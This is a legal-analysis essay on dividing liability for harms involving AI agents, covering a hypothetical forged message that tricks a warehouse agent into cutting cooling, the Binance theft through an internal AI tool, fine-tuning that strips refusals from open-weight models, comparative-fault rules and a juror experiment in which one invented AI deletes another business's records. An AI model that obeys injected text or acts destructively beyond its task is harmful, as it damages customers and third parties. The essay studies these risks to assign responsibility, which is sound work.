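Suppose first that the agent can prepare a shutdown but needs the night manager's approval to carry it out. When the forged message arrives, the agent passes on the request. The manager rings the maintenance firm, which knows nothing about it, and does not approve the shutdown, so the medicines are safe.

If the manager approves without looking, the deployer will be liable for her carelessness because she is its employee, however good its written procedures were. The developer can say that it supplied a check that would have worked, which is a strong argument but not a complete one. People who see dozens of requests a night tend to approve them by habit, so a developer that designed the agent to ask about every trivial change may have made the important request easy to miss.

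The manager might instead check carefully and still be fooled, because the saboteur has also taken over the maintenance firm's telephone line. The deployer has then probably taken reasonable care, and if so, it is not liable even if the crime was foreseeable. The customer can sue the saboteur and perhaps the developer. If neither claim succeeds, the customer or its insurer bears the loss.

Requiring the manager's approval gives much less protection if the requirement is written only in the agent's instructions. The forged message can say that the manager has already agreed, and the agent may believe it. If separate software controls the cooling and refuses to act without the manager's own confirmation, deceiving the agent is not enough. A company that relied on the instructions alone would have trouble arguing that they were a real precaution, because outside text is known to be able to override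 them.

If the agent could cut the cooling without asking anyone, the deployer's defence is weak, because requiring approval would have guarded against the saboteur's crime. The developer's position depends on who chose to leave out that step. If its product required approval for any action that could destroy goods, and the deployer switched this off to avoid paying someone to answer at night, the developer will argue that it supplied a reasonable design. Its defence is far weaker if the product offered no such setting, or if its salespeople described the agent as safe to leave unattended.

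Each state's rules for dividing losses determine how the companies then share the $100,000 and whether a careless company must also cover the saboteur's part.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Two days later, the FBI issued an alert that blamed North Korea for the theft, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and named a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea has rejected the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

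On 3 November, Binance published the fullest account in an incident report, which Muncaster (2026) summarised in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a doctored version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.

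In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for another job. After interviews with fake recruiters, he downloaded a coding "assignment" onto his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software did not detect. On 20 October the hackers used his computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the machines of two wallet engineers, one of whom was the victim of the June attack. That engineer's machine held a digital key, called a token, that let them install programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used his credentials on the other engineer's computer to launch the theft. The first transfers took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours after the attack began.

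The published accounts disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first says the hackers used it to take control of the wallets. But the article's timeline, like Muncaster's, has them using it a step earlier, when they took over the two engineers' computers. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the practice of letting AI write software with little checking, but no step in Muncaster's timeline depends on that practice.

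Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said the new element was the victim's own AI, and that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the stolen credentials needed no AI model.

None of these accounts says that the hackers deceived the tool with prompt injection. They may have used it just as the engineer could have. The difference matters in law. If the tool obeyed text it should have ignored, the question is how its developer trained it. If it let a logged-in employee reach colleagues' machines, whoever set its permissions is more likely to be at fault. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said in late November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the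 year's push to adopt AI. The article does not connect those permissions to the tool, and the evidence may stay incomplete. Binance first traced the theft to one engineer's laptop and later found more points of entry, and its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

Binance could hardly call the crime unforeseeable. It said it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) lists earlier thefts the FBI attributes to the same group, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The June attack had also shown that someone was interested in the wallet team. Like the landlord in *Kline*, Binance knew of the danger and controlled the place that needed protection.

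A claimant would still have to prove carelessness and factual cause. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra questioned what Binance let staff download and run on company laptops, though he accepted that developers' machines are among the hardest to lock down. If the hackers could have reached the token without the AI tool, the tool's poor controls were not a factual cause of the theft, and the claim would have to rest on the other failures.

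Customers may never need to bring such a claim, since Binance has said it will repay everyone who lost funds. Binance then has to pursue the thieves, and even with the US government's help the recovery is partial. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by mid-November the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the roughly $2.7 billion that crypto platforms had frozen. The launderers were moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Customers of an exchange with smaller reserves would have had to chase the money themselves or sue the exchange.

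### The user who orders the harm

A user who tells an agent to commit fraud is liable much as if he had committed it himself. Under the "innocent agent" doctrine, criminal law has long treated someone who uses a child or an unwitting messenger to commit a crime as the person who committed it. Mukherjee and Chang draw on this doctrine for AI systems. They also mention an older model from Roman law, under which a master was fully liable for dealings he had ordered his slave to make. If the slave ran a business with a fund the master had granted, the master was liable for dealings he had not ordered only up to the value of that fund.

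Claims against the developer face the rule that makers of ordinary goods are not liable for their buyers' crimes. Mukherjee and Chang expect developers to invoke *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copying because the machine had substantial lawful uses. A general-purpose AI model has more lawful uses than most products. *Sony* is a copyright case, but the courts that dismissed claims against fertiliser and gun makers reasoned similarly.

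The developer's continuing involvement in how its model is used weakens the comparison. A fertiliser company never learns what a buyer is mixing, but a developer that hosts its model processes each request, can train the model to refuse, and can close an account. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a man the work address of a young woman, and he went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a business that sells personal information must take reasonable care towards the person concerned, because stalking is a foreseeable result. An AI agent that finds a named woman's address for a stranger performs much the same service, although perhaps no human at the company behind it knows about the request.

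The case for liability is stronger when a company knows about a particular user. If its staff have seen someone repeatedly ask a model to help him hurt his neighbour, the company resembles the shop that sold the rifle. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, discusses a related cyberbullying case in which parents who learned of their child's harmful conduct online had a continuing duty to supervise. He thinks AI companies have a similar duty to watch for harm after release and correct it.

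When a fraudster clones a woman's voice to fake her kidnapping, the developer of the voice tool may not be liable for the ransom her family pays. The developer could foresee impersonation and could have required proof that the speaker consented. If it took neither that precaution nor an equivalent one, a jury might well find it careless. But the family lost only money, so its claim would probably fail unless courts adopted the wider duty that Ramakrishnan proposes.

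Misuse can also defeat the claim against the developer. If a user gets past reasonable safeguards, for example by disguising his purpose for weeks, the developer was not careless. If he could have gotten the same help from a library or a rival's model, the developer's lapse made no difference. Otherwise, the user's malice should usually reduce the developer's share of fault but not end its liability, provided the misuse was one of the dangers that made the safeguard necessary.

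Hilbert would grade responsibility by how specific and foreseeable each party's intention was. He divides the making of an AI system into layers, from choosing what to train it to pursue, through deployment, to the user's prompt and later supervision. The approach fits a malicious user well, because an order to defraud a particular family is far more specific than a decision to train a model to be helpful. It is less useful for deciding whether the developer should pay anything. Every developer chose a training goal, so under this approach every developer contributed to every harm its system causes. A court would still need the ordinary test of reasonable care to separate careful developers from careless ones.

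### When someone removes the safeguards

New York's highest court has twice considered whether a manufacturer is liable when someone removes or alters a machine's safety guard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up work, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because manufacturers do not have to build safety features that nobody can defeat. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager was hurt by a meat grinder that was missing its guard. The court kept the *Robinson* rule but held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

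Other states are harder on manufacturers. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a manufacturer could remain liable for an unsafe design even if someone later altered the product, as long as the alteration was foreseeable.

Applied to AI, the New York rule would favour a developer whose customer had disabled its filters or retrained its model to stop refusing requests. The customer would be the careless or malicious party, and Hilbert likewise attributes the decision to omit safeguards to the deployer. The developer is in a worse position if it sold the unfiltered version itself, or offered a setting that removed the filters without asking why the customer wanted it. In the Hugging Face incident, no customer had removed the filters, because OpenAI itself was running a model without its usual ones.

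Models with open weights make these cases harder. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own computers. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used a budget under $200 to retrain an open model from Meta so that it rarely refused harmful requests. Since then, no developer of an open model has been able to claim credibly that it did not expect people to remove the model's refusals.

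Under the *Restatement (Third)*, that foreseeability could make the release careless. The developer cannot monitor users, close accounts or recall the model once the weights are public, so it would have to test beforehand what the model can do without its refusals. Goldberg and Zipursky's objection to enabling torts would weigh against liability, since a developer that publishes weights gives up control as completely as the seller of a car. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that product liability may not cover, which would leave claimants with negligence.

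The family would also find it hard to prove causation. If several open models of similar ability are available, the fraudster could have used another one, so a particular developer's release may not have made the difference. This defence is much weaker for a developer whose open model could do something dangerous that no other available model could.

Someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the altered version is a separate defendant. They cannot defend themselves by saying they made a general product, because removing the protection was all they contributed. A business that builds a paid service on the altered model is its deployer and owes the same care as any other deployer, including precautions against the users a model without refusals is likely to attract.

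## How is the loss divided among several wrongdoers?

When a criminal tricks an AI agent and then disappears, the companies that failed to stop him may be liable for the same loss. A jury then divides the fault by percentages, a method called comparative fault. Suppose that in the cold-store case the jury puts 60% on the saboteur, who is never found, 25% on the deployer, 10% on the developer and 5% on the customer, which ignored the temperature alarm. The customer might recover $95,000 of its $100,000 loss, or $35,000, or nothing, because states disagree about how careless a victim may be and still recover, and about who bears the share of someone who cannot be made to pay.

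### What the percentages measure

The jury compares the parties' conduct because all four were factual causes of the whole loss. A 25% share therefore does not mean that the deployer physically caused a quarter of the damage. Section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two factors to weigh. The first is the nature of each person's conduct, including whether the person knew of the danger, was indifferent to it or meant to do harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the loss.

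The saboteur's share is the largest because he wanted the goods to spoil. The deployer knew what was in the store and could have prevented the loss with a phone call. The developer was further removed from the events and faced a harder technical problem. The customer was careless only after the cooling had gone off, when taking care might not have saved all the goods.

No formula turns these considerations into numbers. Another jury might give the deployer 15% or 40%, and an appeals court would probably let either figure stand. Small differences can matter a great deal, because many states attach legal consequences to particular percentages. Experiments can test how people choose such figures when an AI system is involved.

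### The victim's own share

Under the rule of contributory negligence, the customer's 5% share of the fault would bar its claims against both companies. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply that rule, though the District makes an exception for pedestrians and cyclists. A victim's carelessness is no defence to a deliberate wrong, so in Virginia the customer would still have a sound claim for the full $100,000 against the deliberate wrongdoer, but it cannot find that party.

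About ten states, including California and New York, apply pure comparative fault, which reduces the victim's damages by the victim's percentage of fault. The customer's claim in those states is worth $95,000. A customer with 90% of the fault could still claim $10,000.

Most other states reduce the award in the same way but end the claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches a limit. The claim ends at 50% in states such as Georgia and Colorado, and only above 50% in states such as Texas, a rule lawyers call a 51% bar. Florida replaced pure comparative fault with a 51% bar in 2023, and Louisiana did the same at the start of 2026. The two limits give different results only when the victim's share is exactly 50%. A customer with that share would collect $50,000 in Texas and nothing in Georgia. At 51%, it would collect nothing in either state but $49,000 in California.

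The outcome also depends on whose fault the jury compares with the victim's. Connecticut's statute, reproduced in the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Barry v. Quality Steel Products, Inc.* (2003), bars the claim if the victim's negligence was greater than the combined negligence of the people from whom the victim seeks recovery. Suppose that a careless maintenance contractor, now dissolved, had sent the shutdown notice by mistake. The jury assigns 45% of the fault to the contractor, 30% to the customer and 25% to the two companies together. If the customer sues only the companies, it loses because its 30% exceeds their 25%, even though 70% of the fault was other people's.

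### Who bears the share of someone who cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The deployer pays $25,000 and the developer $10,000, so the customer collects $35,000 and bears the saboteur's $60,000 as well as its own $5,000.

Under joint and several liability, the customer may collect up to $95,000 from either company. It cannot collect twice, but it can choose the defendant with more money or better insurance. Nguyen and colleagues give the extreme example of a victim with 1% of the fault, a rich defendant with 1% and a poor one with 98%. The victim may collect $99,000 of a $100,000 loss from the rich defendant.

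A defendant that pays more than its share may claim contribution from the others. If the customer takes all $95,000 from the developer, the developer can recover $25,000 from the deployer, but its $60,000 claim against the saboteur is worthless. Unless the court makes the deployer share that shortfall, the developer ends up paying $70,000 for 10% of the fault. If the two companies split the shortfall in proportion to their fault, 25 to 10, the deployer pays about $67,857 in total and the developer about $27,143.

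A third approach spreads the missing share over everyone left, including a careless victim. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, recommended it. The remaining 40 points are treated as the whole, so the deployer pays 25/40 of the loss, the developer pays 10/40, and the customer bears 5/40.

| Rule, if the saboteur pays nothing | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Customer bears |
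|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $25,000 | $10,000 | $65,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the companies sharing the missing part | $67,857 | $27,143 | $5,000 |
| Missing share spread over everyone at fault | $62,500 | $25,000 | $12,500 |

The differences grow if the deployer goes bankrupt too. Under several liability, the customer collects $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the full $95,000. If the court divides the uncollectible shares between the developer and the customer, the developer pays $66,667 and the customer bears $33,333.

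States have combined these rules in many ways. *Joint and Several Liability*, a set of charts by the law firm White and Williams, lists Delaware, Maine and the District of Columbia as having traditional joint and several liability, and Kentucky as limiting each defendant to its own share. Other states use a threshold. Texas makes a careless defendant liable for the whole award only if its share exceeds 50%, and Pennsylvania and New Jersey set the threshold at 60%. On the jury's figures, neither company would reach the threshold in any of these three states, so the customer would collect $35,000. In Illinois the threshold is 25%, and a single percentage point could decide whether the deployer meets it.

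California's rule depends instead on the type of damage. Under Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, careless defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills or ruined goods, but each pays only its share of non-economic losses, such as pain. The medicines are an economic loss, so the customer could collect $95,000 from either company.

Connecticut starts from several liability but lets a claimant return to court within a year of the final judgment to show that part of it is uncollectible. If that part is for economic loss, the other defendants must pay all of it, in proportion to their fault. If it is for non-economic loss, each pays only a share equal to its own percentage of fault. For example, if the dissolved contractor were 60% at fault, with the other shares as before, and its unpaid $60,000 were for pain, the deployer would pay a further $15,000 and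 the developer $6,000, and the victim would lose the other $39,000.

Settlements raise a similar problem. Suppose the deployer settles before trial for $15,000 and the jury then assigns it 25% of the fault. Connecticut reduces the award by the settling party's percentage, so the customer has given up $25,000 for $15,000. Other states subtract only the $15,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer would then owe $80,000, including the $10,000 that the customer did not get from the deployer.

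Legislators have begun to write such rules for AI. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law replacing its AI Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, so it would not help the owner of spoiled medicines.

### A criminal and a careless company on one scale

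The calculations so far depend on a jury being able to compare a forger's fault with that of a company that skipped a confirmation step, which many courts have doubted. Jurors are used to comparing degrees of carelessness, as when two careless drivers collide, but a deliberate wrong seems different in kind. Any jury that does compare carelessness with a deliberate wrong will tend to assign most of the fault to the criminal.

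This creates an awkward result under several liability. A landlord in a dangerous building has a duty to lock the door because an intruder may attack a tenant. If one does, the jury may reasonably assign the intruder 90% of the fault. The landlord then pays only a tenth of the loss, even though the duty existed to prevent such an attack. A worse crime therefore reduces the careless party's share of the loss.

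In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to let a psychiatrist compare his fault with that of a patient who had attacked a nurse, because the attack was the foreseeable danger the psychiatrist's negligence had created. Florida's Supreme Court similarly held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, that a business with inadequate security could not reduce its liability by pointing to the gunman's share of the fault. If a court excludes the saboteur from the comparison in this way, the jury divides 100% of the fault among the deployer, the developer and the customer. If their relative blame stayed the same, they would bear 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, the same percentages as under the rule that spreads the saboteur's share.

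California does compare deliberate wrongdoing with carelessness. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer outside a bar, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. The appeals court limited the bar's liability for non-economic damages to 20%. Those shares are close to the ones in the cold store example, but the bar's customer had suffered pain, and Proposition 51 makes each careless defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain.

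Section 14 of the apportionment Restatement is a compromise. The jury still assigns a percentage of responsibility to everyone, including the criminal. But a defendant whose fault was failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must pay the criminal's share as well as its own. The deployer would owe up to $85,000, its own $25,000 plus the saboteur's $60,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. If the customer also collects the developer's $10,000, it bears only its own 5% of the loss.

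Whether the developer also owes the saboteur's share depends on what it did wrong. If it carelessly did not harden the agent against forged messages, it failed to protect against exactly this crime and might owe up to $70,000. If its only mistake was a bug that delayed the temperature alarm, it pays $10,000, because an alarm is needed whether the cooling fails by accident or by sabotage. Lawyers for AI companies would therefore argue about how to describe the defect, and a claimant would want evidence that the developer knew about prompt injection.

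Section 14 can make a company with 10% of the fault pay for a stranger's crime. That seems harsh on a developer when many criminals can exploit a single weakness against many customers. But somebody has to bear the missing $60,000, and the customer's only fault was ignoring an alarm, whereas the companies had taken on the job of keeping strangers from controlling the equipment. The rule is harder to justify when the defendant had no such job, as with the maker of an ordinary tool that a criminal used.

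Washington State's Supreme Court held in *Welch v. Southland* (1998) that a careless defendant may not reduce its liability by comparing its fault with that of a deliberate wrongdoer. But in *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), the court limited what careless defendants must pay for. Accident victims had hired a claims business whose owner posed as a lawyer. Lorinda Noble, a real lawyer who had worked on the claims, objected to paying for his deliberate wrongs as well as the harm that carelessness had caused. The court agreed that a judge must first separate the damage done deliberately from the rest, and that the careless defendants are jointly liable only for the rest.

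That can work when a fraudster stole some money and a lawyer carelessly lost more. It is hard to apply to the cold store, where a single shutdown spoiled the medicines. A judge would have to divide the loss arbitrarily or assign all of it to the saboteur, which would free the companies from liability.

Other people's carelessness usually doesn't reduce what a deliberate wrongdoer has to pay, if he can be found. In California, neither the victim's negligence nor a third party's reduces what he owes, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that Proposition 51 does not protect such defendants. In that case, a sheriff's deputy had deliberately used unlawful force against a man who died. The deputy owed all $8 million of the non-economic damages, though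 the jury had assigned him only 20% of the fault. The saboteur would likewise owe $100,000.

### When an employee's share becomes the employer's

Under section 13 of the apportionment Restatement, an employer who is vicariously liable for an employee's wrong is liable for the employee's entire percentage of responsibility, even in a state with several liability.

If the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the night manager who approved the forged request without looking, and 5% to the deployer for leaving one person to handle too many requests, the deployer owes both shares, or 25% of the loss. It cannot avoid the manager's share by arguing that most of the carelessness was hers and that the customer should collect the $20,000 from her salary.

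The result may change if the deployer hires an outside monitoring firm. Companies are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, though the law makes exceptions for some duties. If no exception applies, the firm is responsible for its own 20% and the deployer owes only 5%. If the firm goes bankrupt, the customer in a several-liability state collects a total of $15,000 from the deployer and the developer. A warehouse's contract with the customer might prevent this, because the warehouse itself promised to look after the goods.

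An AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no share to pass on to its deployer. Some scholars propose that courts hold deployers vicariously liable for their AI agents. If courts did, section 13 would suggest adding to the deployer's share whatever share a careless human in the agent's place would have had. The deployer would then pay more than it does for its own negligence alone, and the missing confirmation step would matter less.

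### Does comparative fault make superseding cause unnecessary?

Comparative fault can reduce an earlier wrongdoer's share of the loss to a few per cent, so some judges think the law no longer needs the doctrine of superseding cause, which frees that wrongdoer entirely.

In *Barry*, two carpenters were shingling a roof when the platform under them collapsed. The metal brackets holding it were roughly 10% to 12% thinner than the manufacturer's own specification. A co-worker may have attached them with nails that were too small, and the carpenters' employer had provided no other protection against a fall. The jury found that the bracket was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of the accident, but also that the conduct of the employer and its workers had superseded the defect. The carpenters therefore got nothing from the manufacturer or the seller.

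The Connecticut Supreme Court ordered a new trial and abandoned superseding cause for cases involving several acts of negligence. It reasoned that the doctrine had partly served to soften contributory negligence and joint liability, both of which Connecticut had largely replaced. The court saw no sense in letting one negligent party pay nothing because another was careless later, if each should pay in proportion to its fault. It also thought the doctrine made jurors focus on the order of events, when most accidents result from a combination of conditions. The court followed similar decisions in New Mexico in 1999 and Indiana in 2002.

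In *Exxon Co., U.S.A. v. Sofec, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposite position for maritime law. The tanker *Exxon Houston* was delivering oil when a storm broke the chain that held it to a mooring. Within about an hour the captain had brought the ship to a safe position, heading out to sea. He then went more than an hour and a half without having anyone plot its position, turned towards the shore and ran onto a reef. Exxon lost the ship and sued the mooring's operators and manufacturer. The trial judge treated the captain's negligence as Exxon's own and held that it was the superseding and sole proximate cause of the loss, so Exxon recovered nothing.

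Exxon argued that maritime law had adopted comparative fault in 1975 and should therefore give the mooring companies some share of the loss. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, seeing no inconsistency between comparative fault and dividing damages only among wrongdoers whose acts were proximate causes. Superseding cause is one way of deciding who they are. The mooring companies' lawyers said that at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still recognised superseding cause, and Exxon did not dispute the figure. That count is out of date because New Mexico, Indiana and Connecticut have since changed their rules.

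The courts disagree less than they appear to. *Barry* kept proximate cause, so a jury following it could still decide that a broken mooring chain was not a proximate cause of a grounding more than two and a half hours later, after the ship had escaped the danger. The jury would reach the same result as in *Exxon* by asking whether the grounding was one of the risks created by a weak chain. The two approaches conflict when the jury thinks it was and also thinks the captain behaved extraordinarily badly. If the loss were $10 million and the mooring companies had 10% of the fault, Exxon would then collect $1 million under *Barry* and nothing under the superseding cause doctrine.

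Hooke (1999) argues in *Collision at sea* that superseding cause is incompatible with pure comparative fault in maritime cases. The argument is persuasive when the later negligence is the claimant's own, because the doctrine then works like contributory negligence. It is less persuasive for a remote defendant in a state with joint and several liability. *Barry* relied on each defendant paying only its own share. In Delaware, a company with 2% of the fault might have to pay almost all the damages, so it has more reason to want a rule that frees it from liability completely.

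*Barry* also left open what happens when the later act is a deliberate wrong, a crime or a force of nature. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court (2019), in a later case about teenagers' criminal recklessness, a lower appeals court had read *Barry* as keeping superseding cause for unforeseeable deliberate wrongs. The question matters for AI agents because the saboteur acted deliberately. Connecticut's statute also does not divide liability between negligent and deliberate wrongdoers, so a company there pays nothing if the forgery superseded its carelessness, and otherwise gets no reduction for the saboteur's share. The company is unlikely to avoid liability this way, because the exception covers only unforeseeable wrongs and forged messages are a well-known danger to AI agents.

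### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best example so far of a jury dividing fault between a careless person and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 miles per hour, above the 45 that the system allowed on that road. He dropped his phone, bent down for it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

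McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and Tesla argued that this made him the sole proximate cause. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). An injury can have several proximate causes, and McGee's admission that he failed to drive safely did not show that he alone was responsible. The plaintiffs' experts gave evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much, which would make his inattention one of the dangers of the design.

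Several facts supported that view. The owner's manual said the steering feature was for highways and other limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In the three months McGee owned the car, the system locked him out 23 times for inattention, but he could get it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the last journey the car detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but neither braked nor sounded an alarm.

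The plaintiffs' case was weakest on factual cause. Their experts conceded that people drop phones and run that stop sign without Autopilot, and one accepted that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done without it. Bloom held that, to get to a jury, the plaintiffs needed evidence that the defects were more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, but did not have to rule out the possibility that it would have happened without Autopilot.

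In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share. Florida makes each careless defendant liable only for its own share of the compensatory damages (several liability), so Tesla owed a third of them. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that this came to $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's family and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total it owed to about $243 million.

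The percentages may also limit the punitive damages. In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages awarded against the defendant. That cap would be about $127 million, based on Tesla's third of the compensatory award. A cap based on the full award would be about $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages. If courts accept Tesla's reading, a company's cap will fall as the jury assigns more of the fault to the driver.

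Who the victim was also mattered. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo had only been standing by a road. If McGee had been hurt and sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the fault would have cut his damages to a third under the law that applied in 2019. For a crash today, Florida's 51% bar would leave him with nothing.

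Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which three other business groups joined in July, argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of such recklessness. The groups say that a manufacturer need not make a product foolproof, and that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will also brake for hazards that don't exist. They warn that companies will leave out useful safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have included more.

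The argument about braking is good, but it does not answer the whole case. The plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors was already limiting its own system to suitable roads, and such limits would have kept a similar system switched off at that junction. According to the brief, these limits were not common practice in 2019. That makes the punitive damages harder to defend but does not by itself make the design reasonable.

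The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

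## How do jurors divide the blame when an AI system was involved?

A verdict form lists only people and companies, so jurors who blame an AI system must put its share of the fault somewhere else. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes in an experiment in November 2026, and registered their predictions before collecting any data. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in all of which the victim lost $100,000:

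- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, using an AI tool and other software, to make fake kidnapping recordings. A scammer found them online and used one to trick her husband.
- A man with kidney disease followed an AI-written diet and his friend's advice to fast as well, and the fasting damaged his kidneys.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later gave long excerpts to other users.
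- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted another business's records from their shared server.

The participants first learned three simplified tests of legal fault: carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second phase, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, they learned a payment rule and repeated the task while a calculator showed what each side would pay or receive.

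Of the 190 participants who passed a check on the facts in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one, mostly where the deployer had also contributed to the harm. Participants assigned the AI some fault in 36 of 91 judgments about the novel and 36 of 97 about the deleted records, but in only 15 of 96 about the kidnapping and 10 of 105 about the diet. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the system that deleted the records and no separate blame to its deployer. Participants who thought AI systems could plan or feel assigned them only slightly more fault than the others did.

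### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer. They measure it against two benchmarks. Under the first, the deployer takes on the AI's whole share, as an employer takes on an employee's. Under the second, the other three shares grow in proportion until they total 100%, which is how several states redistribute a bankrupt defendant's share.

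| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First benchmark: deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second benchmark: all three grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant gave the deployer 25 points less than the first benchmark and 17 points less than the second. The deployer's share also fell below the original 40%. Another participant who began with the same figures moved to 12%, 47% and 41%, which counts as leakage by the first measure but not by the second.

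By the first measure, blame shifted from the AI to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 judgments that had put fault on the AI (73%). It shifted to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the second measure, which leaves out two judgments that had blamed only the AI, it shifted in 26 of 95 (27%). The second figure is better evidence that people turn against users and victims, because the first also includes participants who only rescaled their answers. Those 26 judgments are about 7% of the 389 in the analysis.

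Leakage is not always a mistake. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the deployer had not contributed to the harm, so jurors had no reason to assign it the AI's share. There was also no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without hearing about legal personhood, so some of the changes may have come only from jurors reconsidering their first answers.

When jurors do assign part of the blame to the AI, the victim can lose a lot of money. Suppose each defendant pays only its own share and the user has no money. Using the figures in the table, the victim would collect $30,000 from the deployer, instead of the $55,000 they would collect if the deployer also had to pay the AI's share. California's ban on the autonomy defence would not prevent this, because it limits only what defendants may argue, and jurors could still blame the AI.

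Participants' views of the facts predicted which party they would blame more, but not how much they would blame each one. Before dividing the fault, they said whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have done so. In the second phase, the party that looked worse in these answers received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of 381 comparisons. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of 287 comparisons. These differences matter in states where the victim's claim depends on whether a share is 49% or 51%.

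### Do jurors adjust the percentages to help the victim?

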